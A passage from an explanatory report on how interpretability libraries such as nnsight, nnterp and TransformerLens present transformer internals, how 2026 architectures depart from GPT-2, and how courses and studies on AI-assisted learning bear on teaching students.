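| nnsight, Llama | `model.layers[5].output` | `model.norm` | `lm_head` |
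| nnterp, either | `layers_output[5]` | `ln_final` | `lm_head` |
| HookedTransformer, either | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `ln_final` | `unembed` |
| TransformerBridge, either | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `ln_final` | `unembed` |

nnterp tests each model as it loads. It checks that the modules' outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to one if the user has requested access to them, that edits affect the model's output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. According to Dumas, these tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day.

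Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. A shape test, for example, can't tell an attention layer's output from the residual stream, because both have the same shape. Students can run a stricter test themselves by checking whether

`layers_output = layers_input + attentions_output + mlps_output`

In GPT-2 and Llama, the outputs of the attention and MLP modules are what each layer adds to the residual stream, up to rounding. This isn't true of Gemma 2, although nnterp supports that model and has identified its modules correctly. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each attention layer and MLP in a separate module before adding it to the stream, so `mlps_output` isn't what the MLP contributes. The uniform name is accurate, since it refers to the output of the module called `mlp`, but a student who knows only GPT-2 will assume that this output is also what gets added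 to the stream.

The test on attention weights makes a similar assumption, that the weights sum to one. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models they sum to less than one by design, so correctly read weights would fail the test. Dumas lists gpt-oss among the models for which access to attention weights is still unfinished, but doesn't give the reason.

nnterp covers fewer values than TransformerLens. The 2025 paper leaves queries, keys, values and the MLP's internal activations for future work, so a student who wants them has to go back to nnsight and the original names. The renaming has gaps as well. NDIF's guide warns that nnsight's cache, as of a 0.5 development version, stores values under the original names. The guide's own example nevertheless looks up `model.layers.0`, while the nnsight README finds the same block of GPT-2 under `model.transformer.h.0`.

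nnterp also has a `logit_lens` function, which according to NDIF returns the next-token probabilities at every layer for the last token of each prompt. It is convenient for someone who has already written the lens by hand. A student who starts with the function never has to decide whether to apply the final normalisation, and so may not learn that there is one.

### Why TransformerLens stopped reimplementing models

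Larson calls HookedTransformer's single implementation a beautiful design in theory, because interpretability code written once worked everywhere. In practice, requests for unsupported models accumulated on the project's issue list, and reimplementing each model could introduce bugs.

TransformerBridge needs only an adapter for each architecture. The GPT-2 adapter, for example, specifies that `transformer.h` holds the blocks and `transformer.ln_f` is the final normalisation. The bridge then attaches its standard hook points to each part.

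Errors can still enter through the adapters. The project tests each adapted model's outputs against those of the Hugging Face original and publishes the results in a table of supported models. Matching outputs are good evidence that the bridge hasn't changed the computation, but little evidence that the hooks are named correctly, because reading the wrong value under a familiar hook name doesn't alter the output. A mislabelled value is the more dangerous error for a student. It may also become more common, since Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write first drafts of adapters.

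The bridge is also only partly a wrapper, because it runs GPT-2's attention step in TransformerLens code so that it can offer hooks inside that step. It therefore falls between HookedTransformer and nnterp. It gives a student far more named values than nnterp does, but some of them come from TransformerLens code rather than Hugging Face's.

Existing users also lose some loading options by switching to the bridge. The migration guide from TransformerLens lists the options that the bridge dropped in 3.0, including those for spreading a model over several graphics processors and for loading only its first few layers. According to the guide, people whose code already runs and who don't need newer architectures have no urgent reason to switch.

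The single implementation had an advantage for teaching that neither Larson nor the guide mentions. A student could learn how every supported model worked by reading one body of code, where `if` statements marked the differences between architectures. With wrappers, each architecture's code is in a separate Hugging Face file, so a student has to compare the files to find out what the models share.

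### Is unmodified code transparent?

Hugging Face's developers wrote their code to run and train models, and some of it is hard to read for that reason. A student who opens GPT-2's attention module with `.source` to look for the softmax finds a call to `attention_interface`, which can be any of several routines depending on a setting. HookedTransformer computes the scores, the mask, the softmax and the average in separate steps, with hook points at the scores and the pattern. A reimplementation can therefore make the mathematics easier to follow than the original code, though it may differ from the original in some detail.

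The Hugging Face version is also only one of several programs that can run a model's weights. nnsight supports vLLM, an engine built for fast text generation. In the 0.6.2 README's GPT-2 example for vLLM, the logits are at `model.logits`, while in the Hugging Face version they are at `model.lm_head`. Some models are downloaded with custom code, which TransformerBridge will run only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. A student who says they traced "the original model" should be able to say which code and version they ran.

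The weights can differ between implementations as well. Meta's Llama code applies rotary position embeddings to neighbouring entries of each query and key, so entries 0 and 1 rotate together. Hugging Face's code pairs each entry in the first half with one in the second half, so in a head of width 128, entry 0 rotates with entry 64. To make Meta's weights work with this code, Hugging Face's conversion script reorders the rows of the query and key matrices.

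The reordering changes queries and keys in the same way, so the attention scores are the same in the Hugging Face and Meta versions of Llama. But a student who traces the Hugging Face version and reports that entry 64 of a query belongs to the fastest-turning pair is describing a layout that Meta's version doesn't have.

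## Which parts of current models does the GPT-2 picture leave out?

Some models released in 2026 still follow GPT-2's plan. IBM's Granite 4.1, for example, is a stack of 64 attention layers, each followed by an MLP. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes how similar GPT-2 looks to models as recent as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. Other 2026 models change the parts, and a student who knows only GPT-2 will make wrong predictions about them. Many of the changes reduce the memory or computation needed for long inputs. Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that memory use and attention computation become the main constraints because reasoning models and agents keep more tokens in context.

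The table compares GPT-2 small with two open-weight models with published configurations. Qwen3.5 4B, from Alibaba, is small enough for a student to run, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is not. The figures come from Qwen's model card and DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| | GPT-2 small | Qwen3.5 4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 | 32 | 43 |
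| Residual numbers per token | 768 | 2,560 | 4 × 4,096 |
| Layers that move information between tokens | 12 attention | 24 linear attention, 8 gated attention | 2 sliding-window attention, 41 compressed attention |
| What follows each of them | An MLP | An MLP | 7 of 257 small MLPs |
| Parameters used per token | All 124 million | All 4 billion | 13 of 284 billion |

Outsiders can't fill in such a table for most closed models, because the developers disclose neither the weights nor the full architecture. Students can't assume that those models resemble any column.

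### Normalising what a layer writes

Like Gemma 2, Gemma 4 normalises what a layer writes as well as what it reads. Keras' *Gemma4Backbone model* counts four norms in each block, one before and one after both the attention layer and the MLP, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that all are RMSNorms. The attention step becomes

`x_mid = x + RMSNorm(Attention(RMSNorm(x)))`

Halving an attention layer's output halves what the layer adds to the residual stream in GPT-2, but changes almost nothing in Gemma 4, because Gemma 4 uses a second norm to rescale the output to the same size before adding it to the residual stream.

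The heads in a layer also no longer contribute independently. Suppose two heads write `(3, 0)` and `(0, 4)`. Their sum has a root mean square of 3.54, so the layer adds `(0.85, 1.13)`, ignoring the learned scale. If a student removes the second head, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the layer adds `(1.41, 0)`. The first head's contribution has grown by two thirds, although its output hasn't changed. GPT-2's final LayerNorm has a similar effect on ablations, but in Gemma 4 this can happen in every layer.

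HookedTransformer 2.x places `hook_attn_out` after the extra norm, so the hook still returns what the attention layer adds to the residual stream. The per-head values at `hook_result` are taken before that norm, so their sum no longer equals `hook_attn_out`.

The trained weights evidently depend on these norms, so a student can't safely delete them to simplify the model. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) replaced the output norms in a trained Gemma model with identity functions and left the weights unchanged. The study's measure of how the residual stream develops across layers collapsed.

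Output norms are now common. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of fact sheets on open-weight models, lists norms on both sides of each layer in Domyn Edge (3.9 billion parameters), an Aleph Alpha model (78 billion) and a Meta model (29.6 billion). MaxText, Google's training code, has another norm in the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which rescales the combined output of the selected experts before the model adds it to that of the shared experts.

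### Neurons that multiply two readings

A GPT-2 neuron takes one dot product with the vector it reads and passes the result through GELU. Its value can be large and positive but never falls below about -0.17. Most newer models use a gated MLP, usually in a form called SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two dot products:

`neuron = SiLU(x · g) * (x · u)`

SiLU is a curve much like GELU, and `g` and `u` are separate learned vectors. If `x · g` is 2 and `x · u` is 3, the neuron's value is SiLU(2) × 3 = 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If `x · u` is -3 instead, the value is -5.28, so the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction even though the gate value is still 1.76.

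Students often interpret a neuron by collecting the texts on which its value is highest. For a gated neuron, that would miss every text on which the value is large and negative. In HookedTransformer 2.x, `mlp.hook_pre` gives the gate, `mlp.hook_pre_linear` gives the linear part it multiplies, and `mlp.hook_post` gives the product. A student who reads only `hook_pre`, because it was the right hook in GPT-2, can't tell whether the neuron's value is positive or negative.

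The product also complicates ablation. Suppose one head supplies the whole gate reading of 2 and another supplies the whole reading of 3. Removing either head takes the neuron's value from 5.28 to zero. The two effects add up to 10.57, twice the neuron's original value, so no division of that value into separate shares will match both experiments.

During training of DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek also limited the two readings, clamping the ungated one to between -10 and 10 and capping the gate at 10. This removed extreme values that had made training unstable. Pushing a reading past its limit has no effect, and the gradient through it is zero there. A reimplementation without the clamp would match the original on most tokens but differ on the unusual ones whose readings exceed the limits.

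### Different weights for different tokens

In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights used depend on the token. Each block of DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 256 routed experts, which are small gated MLPs with 2,048 neurons each, and a shared expert that always runs. For each token, a router scores the routed experts and selects six, one of about 369 billion possible sets. The whole model has about 22.6 million neurons, compared with 36,864 in GPT-2 small, but only about 616,000 of them process any one token.

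A neuron in an expert that isn't selected for a token has no value at that token, whereas a GPT-2 neuron's near-zero value is computed from the input vector. A cache or plot that fills in missing values with zeros makes the two cases look alike.

Routing also makes some effects abrupt. In GPT-2, a slightly larger edit to the residual stream has a slightly larger effect, but in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a slightly larger edit can swap one expert for another. Activation patching has a related problem, since an expert that ran on the clean prompt may not have run on the corrupted one, so there is no activation to replace.

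There are two ways to remove an expert, as there were two ways to stop a head attending to a token. Setting the expert's output to zero leaves five routed experts at that token and measures what the removed expert contributed. Preventing the router from selecting it brings in the expert with the next highest score, which shows what the model would do if the removed expert didn't exist.

In the first three blocks of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the router assigns experts by applying a fixed hash function to the token's number in the vocabulary, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts in a sentence about rivers and one about money. From the fourth block on, "bank" can go to different experts in the two sentences. A student could check this by comparing the router's choices, but some libraries don't make them easy to access. In nnterp, for example, `mlps_output` gives only the experts' combined output,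 and Dumas lists access to router scores as future work.

Qwen also publishes a mixture-of-experts relative of the 4B model, with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It keeps the same repeating sequence of attention types but replaces each MLP with experts, so a student can learn the two changes one at a time.

### Layers without an attention pattern

Three out of every four blocks in Qwen3.5 4B have no attention pattern to plot. They use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. A GPT-2 head keeps a key and a value for every earlier token and compares its query with all of the keys. A DeltaNet head instead keeps one matrix `S` and updates it at each token. With vectors as columns, the standard update is

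`S_new = a * (S - b * (S k) kᵀ) + b * v kᵀ`

Here `k` is the token's key, scaled to length 1, and `v` is its value. The model computes `a` and `b`, both between 0 and 1, from the token's vector. The head removes some of what it has stored under this key, shrinks the rest, and stores the new value under the same key. It then multiplies `S_new` by the query to get its output.

Suppose two tokens have the same key, and their values are the single numbers 5 and 9. If a later query matches that key, an ordinary head gives both tokens the same score and returns the average of their values, 7. With `a` and `b` both equal to 1, a DeltaNet head has overwritten the 5 with the 9, so it returns 9.

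A student can expand the update to find the coefficient of each earlier value in a given output. Unlike attention weights, these coefficients can be negative and needn't sum to one, and any token between an earlier value and the output can change that value's coefficient by overwriting part of the matrix.

The matrix also has a fixed size, according to *Qwen3.5 4B*, the notes to a version of the model for phones and other devices. With heads of width 128, each matrix has 16,384 numbers whether the model has read ten tokens or 100,000. It can keep at most 128 independent keys fully separate, so in a long text the head has to overwrite or blend what it stored earlier.

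Interventions also work differently. In GPT-2, a student can stop " of" from attending to " Tower" and leave every other pair of tokens alone. A DeltaNet layer has no entry for that pair. Setting `b` to zero at " Tower" stops the token from writing to the matrix, but this hides it from every later token. To isolate the effect on " of", the student has to run the model with and without this change and copy only the layer's output at " of" from one run to the other.

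The other eight attention layers in Qwen3.5 4B have attention patterns, but a learned gate then multiplies each head's weighted sum of values. A head can put a weight of 0.6 on a token and still pass on almost nothing if its gate is close to zero.

Hybrids of this kind are no longer rare. Raschka's gallery lists Qwen3.8-27B, with 48 DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 69 layers of a similar design and 24 attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano uses Mamba-2, which also carries a fixed-size state. It has 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and only six attention layers, so even the description of a block as attention followed by an MLP doesn't fit it.

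TransformerLens 3.0 supported some hybrids and two Mamba architectures at its release, but Larson called these "rough, proof-of-concept implementations". Uniform names help less with these models, because no library can return a true `hook_pattern` from a layer that doesn't compute an attention pattern.

### When a column isn't a token

DeepSeek-V4-Flash computes softmax attention weights, but most columns of its attention patterns represent several tokens rather than one. Compressed Sparse Attention, one of its two main attention types, merges keys and values so that there is one entry for every four tokens. A small scoring network then selects up to 512 entries for each query. Heavily Compressed Attention, the other type, makes one entry from every 128 tokens and doesn't select among them. Both types also attend to the most recent 128 tokens individually.

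After 10,000 tokens, a head of the first type has 640 columns in its row of the attention pattern, and a head of the second type has 206. A weight of 0.1 on a compressed entry also can't be divided among its tokens, because the model uses a separate set of token weights for each of the entry's 512 numbers.

Short prompts like the Eiffel Tower one are convenient for teaching but barely use the mechanism that makes this model different. With a ten-token prompt, the recent-token window covers every token, the first type adds two compressed entries, and the second adds none.

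In some current models, where a head attends and what information it moves are also less separate than in GPT-2. DeepSeek-V4 uses one vector as both key and value, and the larger versions of Gemma 4 reuse keys as values in their global attention layers. The query-key and output-value matrices then share a factor, so training can't change the information a head reads from a token without also affecting how much the head attends to it.

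DeepSeek-V4 also applies rotary positions to this shared vector and partly reverses the rotation in the head's output. As a result, a token's distance from the query affects what the token contributes, whereas in Llama it affects only how much attention the token gets.

DeepSeek-V4, like gpt-oss, includes a learned term in the softmax that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one. It also projects its heads' outputs in groups and then projects the groups' results. Both projections are linear, so a student can still write the attention layer's output as a sum of one vector per head.

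### Several residual streams

DeepSeek-V4 has four residual streams instead of one. The design, a version of what researchers call hyper-connections, replaces simple addition with

`X_next = B X + C F(A X)`

The four rows of `X` are the streams, each 4,096 numbers wide in the Flash model. `A` combines them into the single vector that the attention or expert layer `F` takes as input. `C` sets how strongly the layer writes to each stream, and `B` mixes the streams with each other. All three depend partly on the current streams, so they vary between tokens.

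Suppose there are two streams of width 1, containing 4 and 0. `A` gives each a weight of 0.5, so the layer's input is 2. `B` combines three quarters of each stream with a quarter of the other, which turns 4 and 0 into 3 and 1. If the layer outputs 6, `C` adds all of it to the first stream and half of it to the second, so the new streams are 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 3 = 4.

The student's old rule that layers only add to the stream fails for each individual stream. The first stream lost a quarter of its contents before the layer wrote anything. But DeepSeek constrains `B` so that its rows and columns each sum to one, so mixing moves content between streams without changing the total. The streams summed to 4 before this layer and 13 after it, and the increase of 9 is the layer's output times 1.5, the sum of its two write strengths. Apart from a small error in the constraint, the sum of the streams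 therefore behaves like GPT-2's residual stream, except that each layer's contribution is multiplied by the sum of its write strengths.

The next layer reads its own weighted combination of the streams, not that sum. For direct logit attribution, a student has to follow a component's output through every later `B` and through whatever step combines the streams before the unembedding. This calculation is linear only if the student freezes the mixing matrices, just as attribution in GPT-2 freezes the final scale. To use a logit lens partway through the model, the student also has to decide how to combine the four streams.

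*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) describes an experiment to find out what the streams do. It records a normal run, freezes the mixing matrices, sets two streams to zero at some layer and measures how far the predicted probabilities move. It then restores one of them. Suppose removing both moves the predictions by 2.0 and restoring the first reduces this to 0.4, a recovery of 80 percent. If restoring only the second also recovers 80 percent, the two streams are largely redundant, but if it recovers 10 percent, the first matters much more. Removing streams one at a time could miss redundant ones, because the remaining stream would make up for the missing one. Freezing the matrices keeps the test simple but prevents the model from rerouting information between streams as it would in an ordinary run.

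Raschka's gallery lists four-stream designs in Tencent's Hy4 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, and his *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* points to another in GLM-5.3-Flash. None of the architectures Dumas tested for nnterp in 2025 has hyper-connections or linear attention.

These designs are still changing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor with simplified hyper-connections and two halves of 20 layers each. According to Raschka, layers in the second half take their long-range keys and values from the final state of the first half. Inkling 2 Mini applies its middle 12 layers three times, so its 24 sets of weights give 48 layer applications. A hook on one of these repeated layers would run three times per forward pass, and a cache with one entry per name would keep only one of the three values unless the library numbered the repetitions.

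### Differences that come from running the model

Some surprises in current models come from the software that runs them. Llama 3.1 8B has ordinary attention patterns, but a student who asks for them may get nothing, because fast attention routines never store them. Storing one layer's patterns for 8,192 tokens would take 4.3 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers.

Libraries show the patterns by switching to a slower routine, which Hugging Face calls "eager" attention. nnterp does so when the user sets `enable_attention_probs=True`. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes the same switch for the Apertus model, where it lets the bridge's hooks return patterns. The two routines compute the same function up to rounding. An empty result from Llama means the software discarded the pattern, whereas Qwen's DeltaNet layers have no pattern to return.

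nnterp finds the attention weights by looking for a particular variable in Hugging Face's code, so a renamed variable can break it. Besides gpt-oss, Dumas's 2025 list of models with unfinished access includes DBRX, Qwen2's mixture-of-experts models and StableLM. nnterp could run all four, so a student could get layer outputs from a model and wrongly take the missing patterns for a feature of its architecture.

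With **key-value caching**, a model generating text processes the whole prompt in its first forward pass. Each later pass processes only the newest token and reuses the stored keys and values of the earlier ones. With the Eiffel Tower prompt, a hook on GPT-2's residual stream receives ten positions in the first pass and one in each pass after that. A head's attention pattern is 10 × 10 in the first pass and 1 × 11 in the second.

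This hook function is meant to erase the first token:

```python
def erase_first(resid, hook):
    resid[:, 0] = 0
    return resid
```

The function erases the first token only in the first pass. In every later pass, position 0 is the newest token, so the function erases that instead. The code runs without an error, and the student may conclude that the first token is essential for fluent text.

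Students can test their understanding of caching by explaining why it gives the same predictions as recomputing everything, up to rounding. It does so because the mask prevents earlier positions from depending on later tokens. Editing the prompt's activations in the first pass can affect the whole generated text, since later layers store keys and values computed from the edited residual stream.

Servers sometimes reuse results from earlier requests. DeepSeek's system keeps compressed keys and values on disk, and when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, it recomputes only part of that shared text. A hook in such a system would receive no residual vectors for the tokens the system skipped.

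**Quantisation** stores numbers with fewer bits. DeepSeek-V4 uses four bits for each weight in its routed experts, so each weight can take at most 16 different values before it is multiplied by a scale factor shared with other weights. The usual four-bit format has no value between 2 and 3, so with a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0245 is rounded to 0.02, an error of 18 percent.

For a student, the effect of rounding the weights depends on whether it happened before or after the model's release. DeepSeek continued training the model with four-bit experts, so the rounded weights are the ones it released. If a student compresses Llama to fit on a laptop, the result is an approximation of the published model, and its activations will differ from those in a paper that used the original. In both cases, folding a norm's scale into four-bit weights produces numbers that the format can't represent,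 so a library has to store them at higher precision or round them again. Larson listed quantised loading among the work still to do on TransformerBridge when version 3.0 came out.

The same weights can give slightly different numbers when a prompt runs alone than when it runs in a batch, because the hardware may add terms in a different order. DeepSeek wrote routines to prevent this. Without them, a router or attention selector could choose differently in the two runs when two scores are nearly equal. Rounding can change the choices of Mixtral's router in the same way.

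### Models that return a score

Developers use reward models to score candidate answers when training language models. Many are ordinary language models with the unembedding replaced by a single learned vector. The model takes the dot product of this vector with its final normalised state, adds a bias and returns one number. It produces no token logits, so `logit_attrs(parts, " Paris")` has nothing to look up.

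*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) adapts the logit lens and direct attribution by replacing a token's unembedding column with the score vector. The natural comparison is then between two answers to the same prompt instead of two next tokens. Nadaf built the library on Hugging Face models because TransformerLens's main analysis tools assume a vocabulary unembedding.

HookedTransformer's default weight processing would break a reward model. It centers the unembedding by subtracting the average column from every column. A reward model has only one column, so the average is the column itself, and centering would set the score vector to zero. Softmax makes centering harmless in a language model, but a reward model has no softmax.

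Nadaf compared each component's attribution with the effect of activation patching, using about 695 pairs of answers on each of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. If attribution found the important components, the two measures should rank components similarly. Their average rank correlation was -0.26 for Skywork and -0.03 for ArmoRM. Nadaf suggests that a single output may make it easier for other components to compensate.

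The method may explain part of the disagreement. Nadaf treats the final norm as absorbed into the score vector but takes that vector directly from the model's weights. If the credits leave out the norm's learned scale, they weight the coordinates wrongly, as happens when an unembedding is used without folding in that scale. ArmoRM also combines 19 scores in proportions that depend on the prompt, while the library's default direction is their plain average. The result is a good reason to test credits by patching, but it is weak evidence that reward models compensate more than language models do.

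### How far behind were the models researchers studied?

In the survey mentioned in the last section, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 papers. A small number of the papers studied models that scored at least 70 percent on MMLU. For models without a published score, they estimated one from similar models. They concluded that a lack of capable open models was only part of the reason the number was small, and that engineering and hardware might also be holding researchers back.

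That count ends in 2024, before any of the 2026 models described here, and it measured performance rather than architecture. The two are only loosely related. Qwen3.5 4B differs from GPT-2 more than the 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 does, so a student can find out where the GPT-2 picture fails without access to a large model.

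## What do courses teach with these libraries, and what do students take away?

A course can shape students' picture of the transformer before they use a library. In ARENA, a free curriculum for technical AI safety work, students write GPT-2 before they load it with TransformerLens. In David Bau's 2026 course at Northeastern University, students start with the logit lens on a website that requires no programming. These two approaches can lead students to different mistakes.

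### ARENA: write the model, then load it

ARENA had five chapters by August 2026, according to the company blog post *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Classmethod, 2026). The largest chapter, on transformer interpretability, has twelve sets of exercises. It opens with "Transformers from Scratch", which covers building, training and sampling, according to *Unit 2* by the course provider BlueDot. The second set introduces TransformerLens and induction heads. nnsight comes later, in exercises on function vectors. These are vectors extracted from a model's activations on examples of a task and added elsewhere to make the model do that task.

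A student who has written LayerNorm line by line knows that it includes a division, and is less likely to think that folding removes the whole operation. The blog post *Building GPT-2 from Scratch* shows how to check a hand-written model by copying in the weights of GPT-2 small from EasyTransformer, the old name for TransformerLens, and comparing the two models' predictions. The EasyTransformer model has to be loaded without weight processing, because folding would leave it with no LayerNorm scale or bias to copy.

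The student's model in that post has the same parameter names and shapes as the reference, so even a model built "from scratch" can follow the library's conventions. The student learns how a head computes its output but hasn't seen how Hugging Face stores the weights.

ARENA repeats the pattern in its newer material. *New ARENA material*, an announcement from the week before 1 March 2026, describes exercises on attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Students write the hooks, the backward passes and the code that prunes the graph before they use circuit-tracer, a library that does all of this. In another exercise, they have to find out why a steering experiment fails.

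The announcement came nearly seven weeks before the release of TransformerLens 3.0, so its statement that each notebook "has been tested and verified" can't cover the finished release. The TransformerLens 3 README lists ARENA's second set as a key tutorial but also marks HookedTransformer as deprecated. The line that loads the model in a copy of the exercises shows which class that copy uses, and therefore whether the weights are processed by default.

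### Northeastern: read the predictions first

Bau's course, Neural Mechanics, puts doctoral students from other fields in teams with computer science students, and each team aims to write a publishable paper. The course requires linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python and PyTorch (Northeastern University, 2026). It is scheduled to cover the logit lens on 13 January, steering a week later, and activation patching on 10 February.

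The first practical session uses Workbench, a website for running experiments on models hosted by NDIF. An abstract titled *NDIF* describes the site as a platform for research and teaching. Students choose Llama 3.1 8B, type "Miles Davis plays the", and get a grid with one decoded word for each token at each layer. The code exercise is optional. Since the course relies on NDIF for this work, the new defaults in TransformerLens 3.0 matter less to its students than to ARENA's.

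Students can therefore experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model in their first week, but they don't have to write any of the steps behind the grid. The tutorial in Northeastern University's *Week 1* gives the formula as the unembedding times the intermediate state, followed by a softmax. The formula leaves out the final normalisation, so a student who coded it for Llama could get the wrong top word.

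The tutorial's equation for a layer is also simpler than Llama:

`x1 = x0 + attention1(x0) + MLP1(x0)`

In the tutorial's equation, the MLP reads the same input as the attention layer, as in Pythia and GPT-J. In Llama, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. Suppose there is no normalisation, `x0` is 1, attention adds 2, and the MLP adds twice what it reads. The tutorial's equation gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and removing attention lowers the result by 2. In Llama's order, the MLP reads 3 and adds 6, for a total of 9, and removing attention lowers the result by 6, to 3. A student who relied on the equation would miss that removing attention also changes the MLP's output.

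The lecture slides could lead students to another mistake. Bau (2026), in *Neural Mechanics Week 1*, summarises the Miles Davis example by saying that layers 23 to 29 "think" about "Miles", layer 30 votes for "horn" and layer 31 chooses "trumpet". But each row of the grid decodes the running total, so it doesn't show what that layer added. Suppose that before layer 30 the logits for "Miles", "horn" and "trumpet" are 3, 2.9 and 1. If the layer subtracts 1 from "Miles", adds nothing to "horn" and adds 1.5 to "trumpet", the new logits are 2, 2.9 and 2.5. The row now shows "horn", although the layer raised only the logit for "trumpet".

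The slides also explain position with sinusoidal vectors, but the Llama model that students open a few minutes later uses rotary positions. This shortcut is reasonable in a one-session review and becomes a problem only if students later look for a position vector in Llama's residual stream.

In their notes from Bau's earlier course, which allow students to "lightly" ignore LayerNorm, Loftus and colleagues also write that LayerNorm's weights fold into the next linear layer "recursively until the end of the residual stream". A student could take this to mean that the scales all collect in the unembedding. In fact, each scale folds into the linear map straight after it and stays there, because the softmax and the MLP's nonlinearity prevent it from moving further. The notes end with a better exercise, in which students must work out the algebra to explain why joining the heads' outputs before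 the output matrix gives the same result as treating each head separately.

Northeastern University's course teaches students how to interpret logit lens results more carefully than how to compute them. Its main example comes from a study in which Llama models translated French into Chinese and the middle layers decoded to English words. Students have to propose experiments that could show whether the model works through English or the unembedding favours English tokens. The tutorial also warns that there is "no causal evidence" that the model uses those English representations. A student who does this exercise properly should be less likely to read the grid of decoded tokens as a series of thoughts.

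According to the *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, Stanford's 2026 course gives causal methods more weight from the start, with "a particular emphasis" on them.

### What is the evidence on learning?

Course materials show what teachers present, which may differ from what students learn. Northeastern University invited students in the 2026 course to join a study of the course's learning outcomes, but the course page reports no results. Researchers could measure the effect of a library convention by teaching one group with GPT-2's processed weights and another with the original weights, then asking both to predict the effects of edits to a model that neither has used.

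Forum posts and personal notes are much weaker evidence. In notes on a paper by Elhage and colleagues, one learner writes that attention heads and MLPs are "doing linear operations on this residual stream". MLPs aren't linear, though the learner may have meant only that they read from the stream and add to it. Even if the learner was mistaken, one set of notes can't show whether the mistake came from the paper, a library or haste.

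*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a forum post, contains an example of a hidden library setting. The modified model makes LayerNorm's divisor constant by setting the small number added under the square root to a trillion, so the root is about a million for any realistic vector. TransformerLens overwrites that number on loading, so the post's code sets it again by hand and then prints logits from both versions to compare them. Students would presumably miss such a setting, but the post shows only that someone who knew the model well had to work around it.

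In research on programming education, Benedict du Boulay used the term "notional machine" in the 1980s for the idealised computer that a programming language presents to learners. In Python, for example, a beginner needs to know that a variable is a name for an object, but not where the object sits in memory. Juha Sorva reviewed the literature in 2013, found that notional machines were a major difficulty for beginners, and argued that teachers should make them an explicit goal of instruction.

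Sorva also suggested that learners may need several notional machines at different levels of detail. An interpretability student needs at least two. One is the transformer, in which block 2 can affect block 8 but not the reverse. The other is the library, which determines when the student's code runs and whether an edit reaches the model. The ordering error in nnsight, for example, concerns only the library. Sorva's review was about introductory programming, so applying the idea to transformers is an analogy.

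### Learning a library with an AI assistant

Many students now first encounter a new library through an AI assistant, and nnsight includes guides for coding agents. ARENA has changed its advice on using AI tools. Earlier editions told students to complete the exercises without GitHub Copilot, because they needed to understand details such as the matrix multiplications in attention. The 2026 announcement generally leans towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster, and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

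*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how this kind of help affects learning. The study recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks concurrently. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs, with instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

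The group with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is 15 percent of the available points, although the paper gives 17 percent. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading, but Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison.

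They watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it for all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
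| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The last row is encouraging but describes only two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been stronger or more curious. Random assignment supports conclusions about the overall effect of having the assistant, but not the claim that any one of these habits improves learning.

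The people without AI encountered a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many of their errors involved Trio's central ideas, such as failing to wait for a task that runs separately. Shen and Tamkin suggest that resolving these errors may have helped people learn. Users of nnsight, like users of Trio, need to know when each piece of code runs. But many mistakes with interpretability libraries raise no error. A student who reads the wrong hook or forgets that the weights have changed gets an ordinary-looking number, so the course has to help students notice such mistakes.

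Typing the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores. Requiring students to type the code themselves would therefore be a poor substitute for asking them to explain it. A ban on assistants may also be hard to enforce. In two pilot studies on another recruitment platform, 35 and 25 percent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

In a second experiment, reported in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand the particular code they have just produced. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered twelve questions about their own code without being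 able to see all of it, and extended the program with only the chatbot to help.

The agent group did better on the first task but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. It did slightly better on the extension, but worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each student's starting code. Most of the students still preferred the agents, which they found quick and easy to use.

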